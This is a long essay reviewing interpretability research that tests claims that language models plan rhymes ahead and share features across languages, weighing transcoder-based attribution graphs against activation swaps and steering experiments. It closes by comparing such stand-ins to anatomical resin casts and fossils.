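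Zhao and colleagues' interventions provide more direct evidence about mechanism. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and wrote 98. The researchers traced this error to a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. Both examples were hand-picked, and the analysis used a Llama with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The repairs therefore show that the features matter in the replacement model. The same change would have to work in the original Llama before it could count as an explanation of the original's mistake.

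## The claim that models plan ahead

Claude 3.5 Haiku takes the intermediate steps that link Dallas to Austin while computing a single word. The claim about planning covers a longer stretch of text. Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku picks a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse, then writes a line that leads up to it. A model could instead improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Both methods can produce the same poem, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

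### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets at most the first condition. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the word in between, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was called. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" meets both conditions.

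This definition is modest enough that a learned link from "accountant" to "an" could meet it. The model doesn't have to compare different ways of reaching its goal.

### Why a readable word is not yet a plan

Many earlier studies looked for planning with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a later word from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the word, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, though counting in twos requires no planning.

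They also tested this by having several models continue the first sentence of a children's story with a sentence that introduced an animal. For Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer (1 is perfect). The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the new animal should have appeared, but it did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model they tested. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. For example, the adjectives in "a small, curious fox" would fit many animals.

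The same gap appears in poetry. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in 14 open models. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word of the second line from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then swapped activations between pairs of prompts, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word:

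| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The rhyme can be decoded at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma uses it much there. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7 per cent. The likely reason is that attention collects the rhyme at the line break, but it is not used from there later. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the differences are far too large to be chance.

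The high figures for the last word don't show planning, because a model that improvised would also attend to the end of the first line once it needed a rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning. A line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved information about the rhyme there.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" and found important features at the line break. Features for the sound of "it" activate features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" there, and these support features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning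 coming together at the end of the line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the final word only when made at the line break.

The plan also seems to affect the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features support features that are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit".

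They then injected either "green" or "rabbit" into 25 randomly sampled poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines fit less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.

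### What the interventions establish

Some of these results would stand even if the graph were wrong. The researchers used transcoder features to decide what to change, but they made the changes in Haiku itself and read the results from the lines it wrote. A change at the line break can determine the last word of the next line and alter the words leading up to it. This meets the definition of planning, at least for a plan a researcher has inserted.

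As with the swap from Texas to California, injecting "green" shows that Haiku can use such a plan, but it doesn't show how much Haiku relies on one. Suppressing "rabbit" comes closer to testing that, but the paper gives no figure for the strength of these interventions.

The claim that Haiku has two candidates ready depends more on the transcoder. Haiku would also switch from "rabbit" to "habit" if it generated a new rhyme only after losing the first. The evidence that "habit" was there from the start is a transcoder feature for it at the line break. The evidence for the order of the steps, from sound to candidate word to output, also comes mainly from the graph. Since the graph takes attention as given, it doesn't explain why Haiku attends to the line break when producing the word.

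The finding that steering works at only one position is also weak evidence of planning, because a push towards a word naturally works best just before the model has to produce it. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a similar test on seven combinations of small open models, cross-layer transcoders and rhymes. Steering again worked at a single position, but in six of the seven cases this was the last token before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. Random features also had their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was much smaller.

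When Jacopin injected a word at the line break, the word came first on the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. In Haiku, the injected word appeared at the end of the line, after words that usually suited it. Making the injected word more likely to come next would not, by itself, explain the Haiku result.

### Short-range planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. They began with sentences in which one word has to agree with a later one:

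| Task | Planned word | Prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | accountant | Someone who handles financial records is | an |
| is/are | 1 | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is |
| el/la | pulpo (octopus) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el |

The first task has 458 descriptions, of which 353 require "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a", which made them right 77 per cent of the time. Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. On the second task, the smaller models often worked out the right number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

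The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which supported features for saying "an". The researchers set these planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. On prompts that required "an", zeroing the features made "an" less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change did much on prompts that required "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

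Boosting the "accountant" feature could raise the output "an" directly, without any further step, if the feature's decoder vector happened to point towards "an". To test for this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with the model's other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as good. The planning features must therefore work largely through later features, as the graph indicates.

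The Spanish task went less well. No model chose "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the researchers found so few of them.

All these plans reach just two tokens ahead, the shortest distance the definition allows. To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines of couplets, written by a larger Qwen model on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme for about 60 per cent of them. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

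The researchers mostly found no backward planning. Steering the model towards a new rhyme changed the middle of its lines as well as the end, but the changes in the middle did not necessarily help lead to that rhyme. To check, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered wording led to it no better than the original wording did.

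The graphs suggest how Qwen rhymes without such preparation. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" activate and make the model attend to the end of the first line, from which it copies the rhyme. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words sooner than usual. When they suppressed the features, the models rarely rhymed.

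In a few couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase. A feature for saying "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used features of this kind to steer the model in ordinary stories, about 10 per cent of the results contained the word and made sense, with the preceding words changed to fit. Planning improved with size throughout the study, so these results don't show what today's much larger models do.

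### Rhymes without transcoders

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion with simpler tools. Their main method is to average a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, do the same for another rhyme, and add the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single token. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them, but adding it at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

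Ma and Rui's swaps also singled out the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Two different methods therefore identify the same place in the same model, and neither needs a transcoder. But the last word matters too. Gemma still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to only the line break or only the last word, but it failed when they blocked both.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, deleted the last word and showed the model the rest without the first line. After "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, the model would have to supply "trick" with no rhyme to guide it. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models chose a word with the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

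The result from Maar and colleagues seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets, although both studies include Qwen-3 models. A difference between the tests may explain this. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. The test by Maar and colleagues removes every other source of the rhyme, so it can detect weaker preparation. But a model might also pass this test without planning, by writing until a rhyming word happened to fit and ending the line there. Maar and colleagues also found that steering changes the words the model favours in the middle of a line, which is some evidence against this explanation.

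Planning a sound is also different from planning a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering towards whole rhyme families. The claim about Haiku is that it plans particular words, which asserts more than planning a sound.

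The carrot couplet gives a different result in a small model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the same first line, and it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end, so the researchers classify this as improvisation.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues then applied their method to short programming tasks. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that promote a token the model will write later. They counted such a feature as part of a plan if suppressing it changed the next token, changed something between it and the later token, and removed the later token. Of 60 tasks the model solved, they labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 received neither label, in some cases because the later token was already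 in the prompt or because suppression produced nonsense.

In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which Python writes as x[1]. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma, and the "1" never appeared. This is consistent with planning, but the "1" may be missing only because the closed bracket left no place for it. Researchers could check this by inserting the comma while keeping the features suppressed.

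Maar and colleagues ran a control of this kind. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if 4 out of 7 are lost, and began the answer with "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers instead wrote "is" themselves, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number as well as the verb. This prompt was unusually responsive, though. Across all the test prompts, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9 per cent of cases.

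Another coding case looks like a false positive. The model has to compute a tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues trace its plan to write a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. At "find", the model has read only that it should write a function to find something, so it can't yet have a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature still changed the program, so a change to how the model reads the prompt can satisfy the criteria.

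The labels do seem to reflect some difference between the tasks. The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. That may just be because the planning tasks are harder.

### When no planned word appears

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They offer two explanations: Haiku may not always plan, or it may plan words for which the transcoder has no feature. The observed share is the product of two unknown ones:

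share of poems with a plan × share of plans the transcoder captures ≈ 0.5

The transcoder shows features for planned words in half of the poems. If those features are real plans, Haiku could be planning in anywhere from half of the poems to all of them, depending on how many plans the transcoder misses. Haiku may also sometimes settle only on a sound, which would appear as a rhyme feature and not as a planned word.

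The injection experiment succeeded in 70 per cent of cases, more than the share of poems with planned-word features. If the two samples are comparable, Haiku can use a planned word even in some poems where the transcoder shows none. But the experiment doesn't show whether Haiku had made a plan of its own in those poems.

A better test would take the poems without planned-word features and replace all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that has a different rhyme. If the next line used the new rhyme, the information was there and the transcoder had missed it. If nothing changed, Haiku had no effective plan at that position, though it might have one elsewhere. The swap also directly changes the first word of the new line, so a change in the middle of the line would not be enough to show backward planning. The altered words would have to lead to the new rhyme better than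 the original ones did, as in the test with deleted last words.

Jacopin made such a swap in small open models after a check of every active feature found no sign of planned rhymes at the line break. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Transcoder failures therefore probably don't fully explain why no planning features were found in these models.

Maar and colleagues report a similar match between features and behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, a sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line, where steering works. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding feature is not active at the line break, and steering there does not work.

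But features can also be missing when the mechanism exists. In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, much like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which one is right. Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features for nouns between ten Chinese prompts. In the largest model, this produced the matching measure word in about half the cases. The graphs often had no features for the specific measure words. The noun features' influence fell by about half when the researchers allowed only direct effects on the output, so later layers were evidently doing something that the transcoders had missed and left in the error nodes.

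The problem is worse outside poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched transcoders for groups of features that could reveal planning in code or cooking, as rhyme features do in verse, and found none. It concludes that this method cannot locate planning in those areas, but leaves open whether models plan there. Rhyme may have its own features because web pages contain so many poems and nursery rhymes.

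### How Anthropic described the result

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for a general audience published the same day as the paper, reports solid evidence that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The paper says more cautiously that the model "often" activates features for possible rhymes before writing a line, and a note adds that this happened in about half the poems. The summary omits that figure.

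The summary qualifies its other main findings, saying that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages and "on occasion" makes up an argument to agree with the user. It does not qualify the statement about planning, although the next sentence makes clear that the evidence comes from poetry, and in the carrot couplet "many words" means the seven words of one line.

The finding that Haiku plans its rhymes is more credible because, according to the summary, the researchers had set out to show that it does not.

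## The claim that models share features across languages

A language model could handle each language with separate machinery or reuse the same machinery for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses a good deal, relying on "genuinely multilingual features", especially in its middle layers. This could mean three things:

- Shared features: some features are active for the same concept in several languages.
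- Shared circuits: these features also do the same work in each language, so changing them has the same effect in all of them.
- A language-independent core: the main part of the computation belongs to no particular language, and the model only translates at the beginning and the end.

A feature for small size could be active on French text without helping to produce the French answer, so shared features don't guarantee a shared circuit. Even a shared circuit could use representations biased towards English, and then it would not be independent of language.

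### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. Haiku completed each with a word for "big" in the right language, and the three attribution graphs looked much alike. Features for small size and for antonyms activate features for saying "large". Other features track the language, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and activate features for saying "large" in that language.

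The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active on all three prompts, which is evidence of shared features. Only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs, and this count is closer to a measure of a shared circuit. It is probably a little low, because pruning may have removed some features that fell just short of the threshold. Both counts cover only the groups that the researchers had already picked out because they looked multilingual, not all the features active on these prompts.

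The interventions are better evidence for a shared circuit. The researchers replaced one part of the computation at a time inside Haiku:

| Part replaced | Where | New features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, the word for "small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
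| Language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

Features found on an English prompt changed the French and Chinese answers in the right way, which would be surprising if each language had its own circuit. The synonym features needed six times their normal strength, so this swap, like the swap of Texas for China, doesn't show how much Haiku relies on them in an ordinary run. But the change took effect at about four times normal strength in all three languages. If the English features only happened to overlap with a separate French or Chinese circuit, they would probably have needed more strength in those languages.

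The graphs leave out a central step, which is how the antonym features act on "large". They seem to do this by changing where attention heads attend, and Lindsey and colleagues give this as a concrete example of a weakness in their method. The swap shows that the antonym features matter in every language, but not whether the same heads respond to them.

### Overlap between translated paragraphs

To see how general this is, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer and each pair of languages, they computed

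overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how much the sets of active features overlap between a paragraph and its translation, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, and the middle layers much less so. This is evidence that the model shares features across languages, but not that those features do the same thing in each language, because the measure only counts which features are active.

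Some of the overlap may come from shared tokens rather than shared meaning. A paragraph about 1945 and its French translation both contain "1945", and often the same names, so features for those tokens will be active in both. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs doesn't remove this effect, since those paragraphs contain different names and numbers. Overlap between English and Chinese is more convincing, because the two languages share hardly any spelling.

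The overlap in features between languages was higher in Haiku than in the small model 18L, particularly for pairs of languages with different scripts. Lindsey and colleagues infer that larger models share more features between languages. That may be true, but the overlap also depends on each model's separate dictionary.

### How a dictionary can hide sharing

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, treat such splitting as a challenge to the idea that a large enough dictionary would reveal a model's true units.

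*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective itself causes feature splitting. Suppose a model stores the French word "petit" as 3 units of "small" plus 4 units of "French", in perpendicular directions. A dictionary with one feature for "small" and another for "French" needs a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature that points along the stored vector needs only √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the sparsity penalty favours a dedicated "petit" feature if the dictionary has room for one.

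Suppose the model stores the English word as 3 units of "small" plus 4 units of "English". If the dictionary has separate features for meaning and language, the two words share one feature out of three, an overlap of 33 per cent. If each word has its own feature instead, the overlap is zero, although the model hasn't changed. Dorrell's analysis is for sparse autoencoders with a penalty on total activation, but the tanh penalty for CLTs would also favour one active feature over two. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, Dorrell finds an optimal solution in which every data point has its own feature.

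The largest CLT for Haiku has three times as many features as the largest for 18L. If the larger CLT splits concepts more finely, the overlap between languages should be lower in Haiku, so splitting would not explain why it was higher. But Haiku probably represents more concepts than 18L, so its CLT could still be the coarser of the two relative to what it has to cover. Haiku's CLT also has more active features per token, which makes chance overlap more likely and is one reason to check each result against the unrelated paragraphs.

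Reconstruction error can push the result either way. Suppose a model represents 60 concepts on both versions of a paragraph, 20 only on the English version and 20 only on the French:

| What the dictionary misses | Features active in both | Features active in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Half of the language-specific concepts | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Half of the shared concepts, on French text only | 30 | 100 | 30% |

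Training several dictionaries of different sizes and sparsity for each model would make the comparison fairer. If every dictionary for Haiku showed more overlap than every dictionary for 18L, the difference would be much more likely to come from the models.

### Dictionaries trained mostly on English

A dictionary trained on little Chinese text may also leave Chinese concepts in the error. A similar gap in the training text may be why Hanna and Ameisen found so few planning features in their Spanish article task.

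A dictionary can also make a model seem to share more across languages than it does. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) measured how clearly 21 languages separate inside Llama 3.1 8B, first in the residual stream and then in the features of Llama Scope, an open set of sparse autoencoders. The features separated the languages less clearly than the residual stream did in every layer. The researchers think English-heavy training data and the design of the autoencoders are both causes.

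One experiment compared two sets of autoencoders that differed only in their training text, with one set trained on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in 21 languages. Each set was used to steer models into a chosen language. In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual set did better on every measure of language and quality. The gains in Llama were smaller.

Another weak point is that a feature's label can fit its behavior on English text but not on other text. Dorrell applied an autoencoder trained on English web text to other kinds of text. One feature that seemed to represent French loan words in English was active very widely on French Wikipedia. Another, which responded to islands and beaches in English prose, responded to nested indentation in computer code.

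Lindsey and colleagues rely partly on such examples when they call a feature multilingual. The swaps depend less on correct labels, because the researchers could read the result in Haiku's French and Chinese answers.

### Models with different mixtures of languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided some of these problems by training their own models and transcoders. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text. They trained a fifth model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of all the languages so that no language would dominate the features.

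They gave each feature a multilingual score:

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

Here p is a language's share of the text sequences on which the feature is active, and the sum runs over the five languages. A feature active equally often in all five scores 1, and one active in only a single language scores 0. A feature split evenly between two languages scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, regardless of how much of the training data was English. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Its shared features can't be English ones, so models don't need English to develop features that work across languages. Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may still lean towards it, so the result doesn't show that such models have a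 neutral core. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in models with only four layers.

The score can be the same for a feature that represents a single concept in five languages and one that responds to unrelated words in all five. Harrasse and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the earliest layers, where features for one token were often also weakly active on unrelated tokens, so they based the score on the 100 sequences that activate each feature most. They also weighted the average by how often each feature is active. As a result, much of the drop in the last layers may come from a few features that are active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in one language.

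Their attribution graphs give some evidence of shared circuits beyond what the scores show. On prompts such as "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four", groups of multilingual features in the middle layers lead to language-specific features near the output. Circuits for function words such as "the" are largely language-specific, so the amount of sharing depends on the word the model has to predict.

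When the researchers switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, words in the new language became much more likely. Making the right word the most likely one usually took further changes or a search for the best intervention strength. The experiment confirms that the late features help determine the output language, but it does not test the shared features in the middle layers.

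One set of results from Harrasse and colleagues is hard to use. They report that 77 to 89 per cent of the features specific to one language are also specific to another. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, which can't be true of most features. The percentages must therefore measure something other than what the definition describes.

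### Grammar in many languages

A study of grammar provides evidence that doesn't depend on transcoders. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for those 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as gender or tense, they trained a classifier on activations from the middle of the model. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

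Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers fell to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter that mattered in the most languages lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small set of widely shared features carries most of the information the classifiers used.

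A classifier can use information that the model ignores, so these results support shared features more than shared circuits. The researchers therefore changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and usually left other grammatical properties alone. Some concepts needed more than one feature, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for individual concepts and languages. The experiment still gives some support for shared circuits, because the same feature had the expected effect in several languages.

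The amount of overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, which suggests that a model doesn't need balanced training data to share grammar between languages. But the researchers trained both autoencoders on mostly English text, which could itself make the two models look alike, though they checked that the autoencoders also reconstruct other languages well.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject, without using a dictionary. They tested 29 languages and five families of models. In each test, they ran a model on two prompts with different subjects, such as "I" and "she", and copied the output of one head from the first run into the second. The change in the model's preference for the right verb form shows how much that head matters. They repeated this for every head to make a map for each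 language, then compared the maps within each model.

Largely the same heads mattered in the 24 languages that change the verb with the subject. The maps were less similar for languages that don't, such as Chinese. English changes the verb only in forms like "she speaks", and its map was closer to those of the first group in exactly these cases. Models therefore seem to reuse heads where languages require the same grammatical operation, which is good evidence for a shared circuit of limited scope. This evidence also covers attention, the part of the computation that the graphs for "small" take as given.

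The maps record the size of each head's effect but not its direction, so similar maps don't prove that a head does the same thing in both languages. Gidi and colleagues also found that the shared heads divide their attention in similar ways between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt. With only three categories, though, heads that do different things could look alike. The prompts were also artificial exercises in conjugating a given verb.

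### English as the default

The idea of a language-independent core has the most evidence against it, some of it from the antonym study itself. The multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depend more on features for saying a word in a particular language. The features for an English quotation mark mostly work indirectly, by suppressing other features that would push the answer away from English. Lindsey and colleagues describe the result as a multilingual representation in which English is the default output.

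Dictionaries tend to contain few features specific to English. Harrasse and colleagues found fewer very frequent language features for the dominant language, and suggest that a model needs to mark its default language less explicitly. *LangFIR* (2026) also found fewer features specific to English than to other languages in Llama 3.1 8B, but suggests that general concepts may be so entangled with English that an autoencoder can't separate the two. If so, some features that look language-independent are partly English. *LangFIR* used the Llama Scope autoencoders, which separate languages poorly, so the choice of dictionary may partly explain its result.

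Steering experiments show the same asymmetry more directly. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that pushing two models towards English was much easier than pushing them away from it. When the researchers removed the direction for the current language, the models went back to English.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, traced when the language and the content of an answer take effect. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a prompt about a different sentence.

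In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, three things happened at different depths:

| Layer | Effect of the copied vector | Does it have to come from the same sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 | The output switches to English, if the successful prompt asked for English | No |
| 17 | The content of the answer begins to carry over | Yes |
| 22–24 | The output switches to another target language, in a minority of cases | Not the point of this test |

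Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths, though the stages were less distinct in Llama. At the last token, the model therefore already allows an English answer before the content arrives, and it selects other languages later. This is hard to reconcile with a core that treats all languages alike. But the experiment changed only the last token, so the model may have computed the content earlier, at other positions and in a form that favours no language.

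A model can still represent content and language largely separately even if English has a privileged place. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers changed the concept and the output language independently, much as in Haiku. These results support the claim that languages share circuits, with a separate signal for the language, which is weaker than the claim that the model has a language-neutral core.

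Qian and Scherrer also tried to produce the switch to English with sparse autoencoder features. Copying the whole vector, or adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts, turned 76 to 97 per cent of Gemma's outputs into English. Changing the features they had identified for the languages left the share of English outputs at its usual 0 to 5 per cent, even at four times the normal strength. The autoencoder reconstructed the vectors fairly well overall, with an error of only 4 to 10 per cent of their length, but the 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that causes the switch.

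The result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations well and still lack usable features for a signal as important as the choice of English. A graph built from such a dictionary would make the middle of the model look more language-neutral than it is. Qian and Scherrer point out that another dictionary might capture the missing direction, and the result may not hold for transcoders, which are not autoencoders.

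## Casts, model organisms and fitted stand-ins compared

The claims about reasoning, planning and languages all depend on using a stand-in that researchers can read to draw inferences about a model that they can't. Anatomists make the same kind of inference when they study blood vessels from resin casts, as do geneticists when they learn about human genes from flies. These older stand-ins are a useful comparison because scientists have had a long time to learn what justifies the inference, what makes it fail and how to notice a failure.

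### Casts

After mud buries a shell and hardens into rock, water may dissolve the shell and leave a mould, a cavity with the shell's outer surface imprinted on its walls. If minerals then fill the mould, they form a cast with the same outer shape as the shell. Because contact with the original fixed that shape, the cast can be accurate even in details that nobody thought to look for. But the shell's own material is gone, and so is any structure that never touched the mud. Similarly, researchers can use a cast of the inside of a skull to estimate the size of brain areas near the surface, but the cast doesn't preserve the structure underneath.

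Anatomists make casts of blood vessels. *Blockade of IGF2R improves muscle regeneration and ameliorates Duchenne muscular dystrophy* describes one way to do this. The researchers flushed the blood out of dead mice and slowly injected liquid acrylic resin through the heart. Once the resin had hardened, they soaked the muscles in a strong alkali for a week to dissolve the tissue. This left a solid copy of the space inside the vessels, which they examined under an electron microscope.

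Resin casts are inaccurate for physical reasons that anatomists can study. Shih, Peiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Non‐linear shrinkage of Batson's #17 resin during vascular corrosion casting*, measured how much a widely used resin shrinks as it sets. It lost 3.4 per cent of its diameter in plastic syringes but 19.6 per cent in the aortas of rats, where curves and branching angles also changed. If a cast of a rat's aorta were 1.6 mm across, correcting for the shrinkage measured in aortas would give a true diameter of 1.99 mm, while the syringe figure would give only 1.66 mm. The shrinkage doesn't affect a count of the branches, but the uncorrected cast would make the aorta's resistance to smooth flow look about 2.4 times too high, because resistance is inversely proportional to the fourth power of diameter.

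Casts can also lack vessels that exist. Casts of a leg vein had shown no openings into it from the tiny vessels that supply its wall, but *A Brief Comment on Vasa Vasorum of Human Saphenous Vein* points out that resin is usually much thicker than blood and may hardly enter small vessels, especially in dead tissue. Other vessels break off after casting, and according to *A Method to Visualize and Quantify the Intraosseous Arteries*, some loss of very small vessels during rinsing is probably unavoidable. A branch missing from a cast is therefore weak evidence that the body has no such vessel, just as a step missing from a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't take it.

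A transcoder is like a cast in that the original partly determines its form. Training brings its outputs close to the MLP's on billions of tokens, much as the vessel wall holds the resin in place. But training matches the MLP's outputs, while researchers want to know how the model produces them. Training also penalises a transcoder for having many active features, and casting has no equivalent penalty. If it did, the resin would merge several thin vessels into one thick one wherever the result still roughly filled the space. The cast would be easier to read than an accurate one, and measuring its overall size would not reveal the error.

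As with the gap between syringes and aortas, a transcoder's average error on ordinary text may be far too low an estimate of its error on the unusual prompt a researcher wants to study, such as a jailbreak in scrambled spelling. But the procedure leaves the language model intact, unlike the tissue, so researchers can run the model again on the same prompt, measure the error there and alter any part of the model.

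### Fossils and other proxies

Researchers who study the distant past cannot go back to the original. Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, calls fossils and similar remains traces, meaning that causal chains connect them to the past events that left them. Miyake, in a review of Currie's book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, notes that scientists can neither observe the past directly nor manipulate it. They have to work out what happened to the evidence before it reached them.

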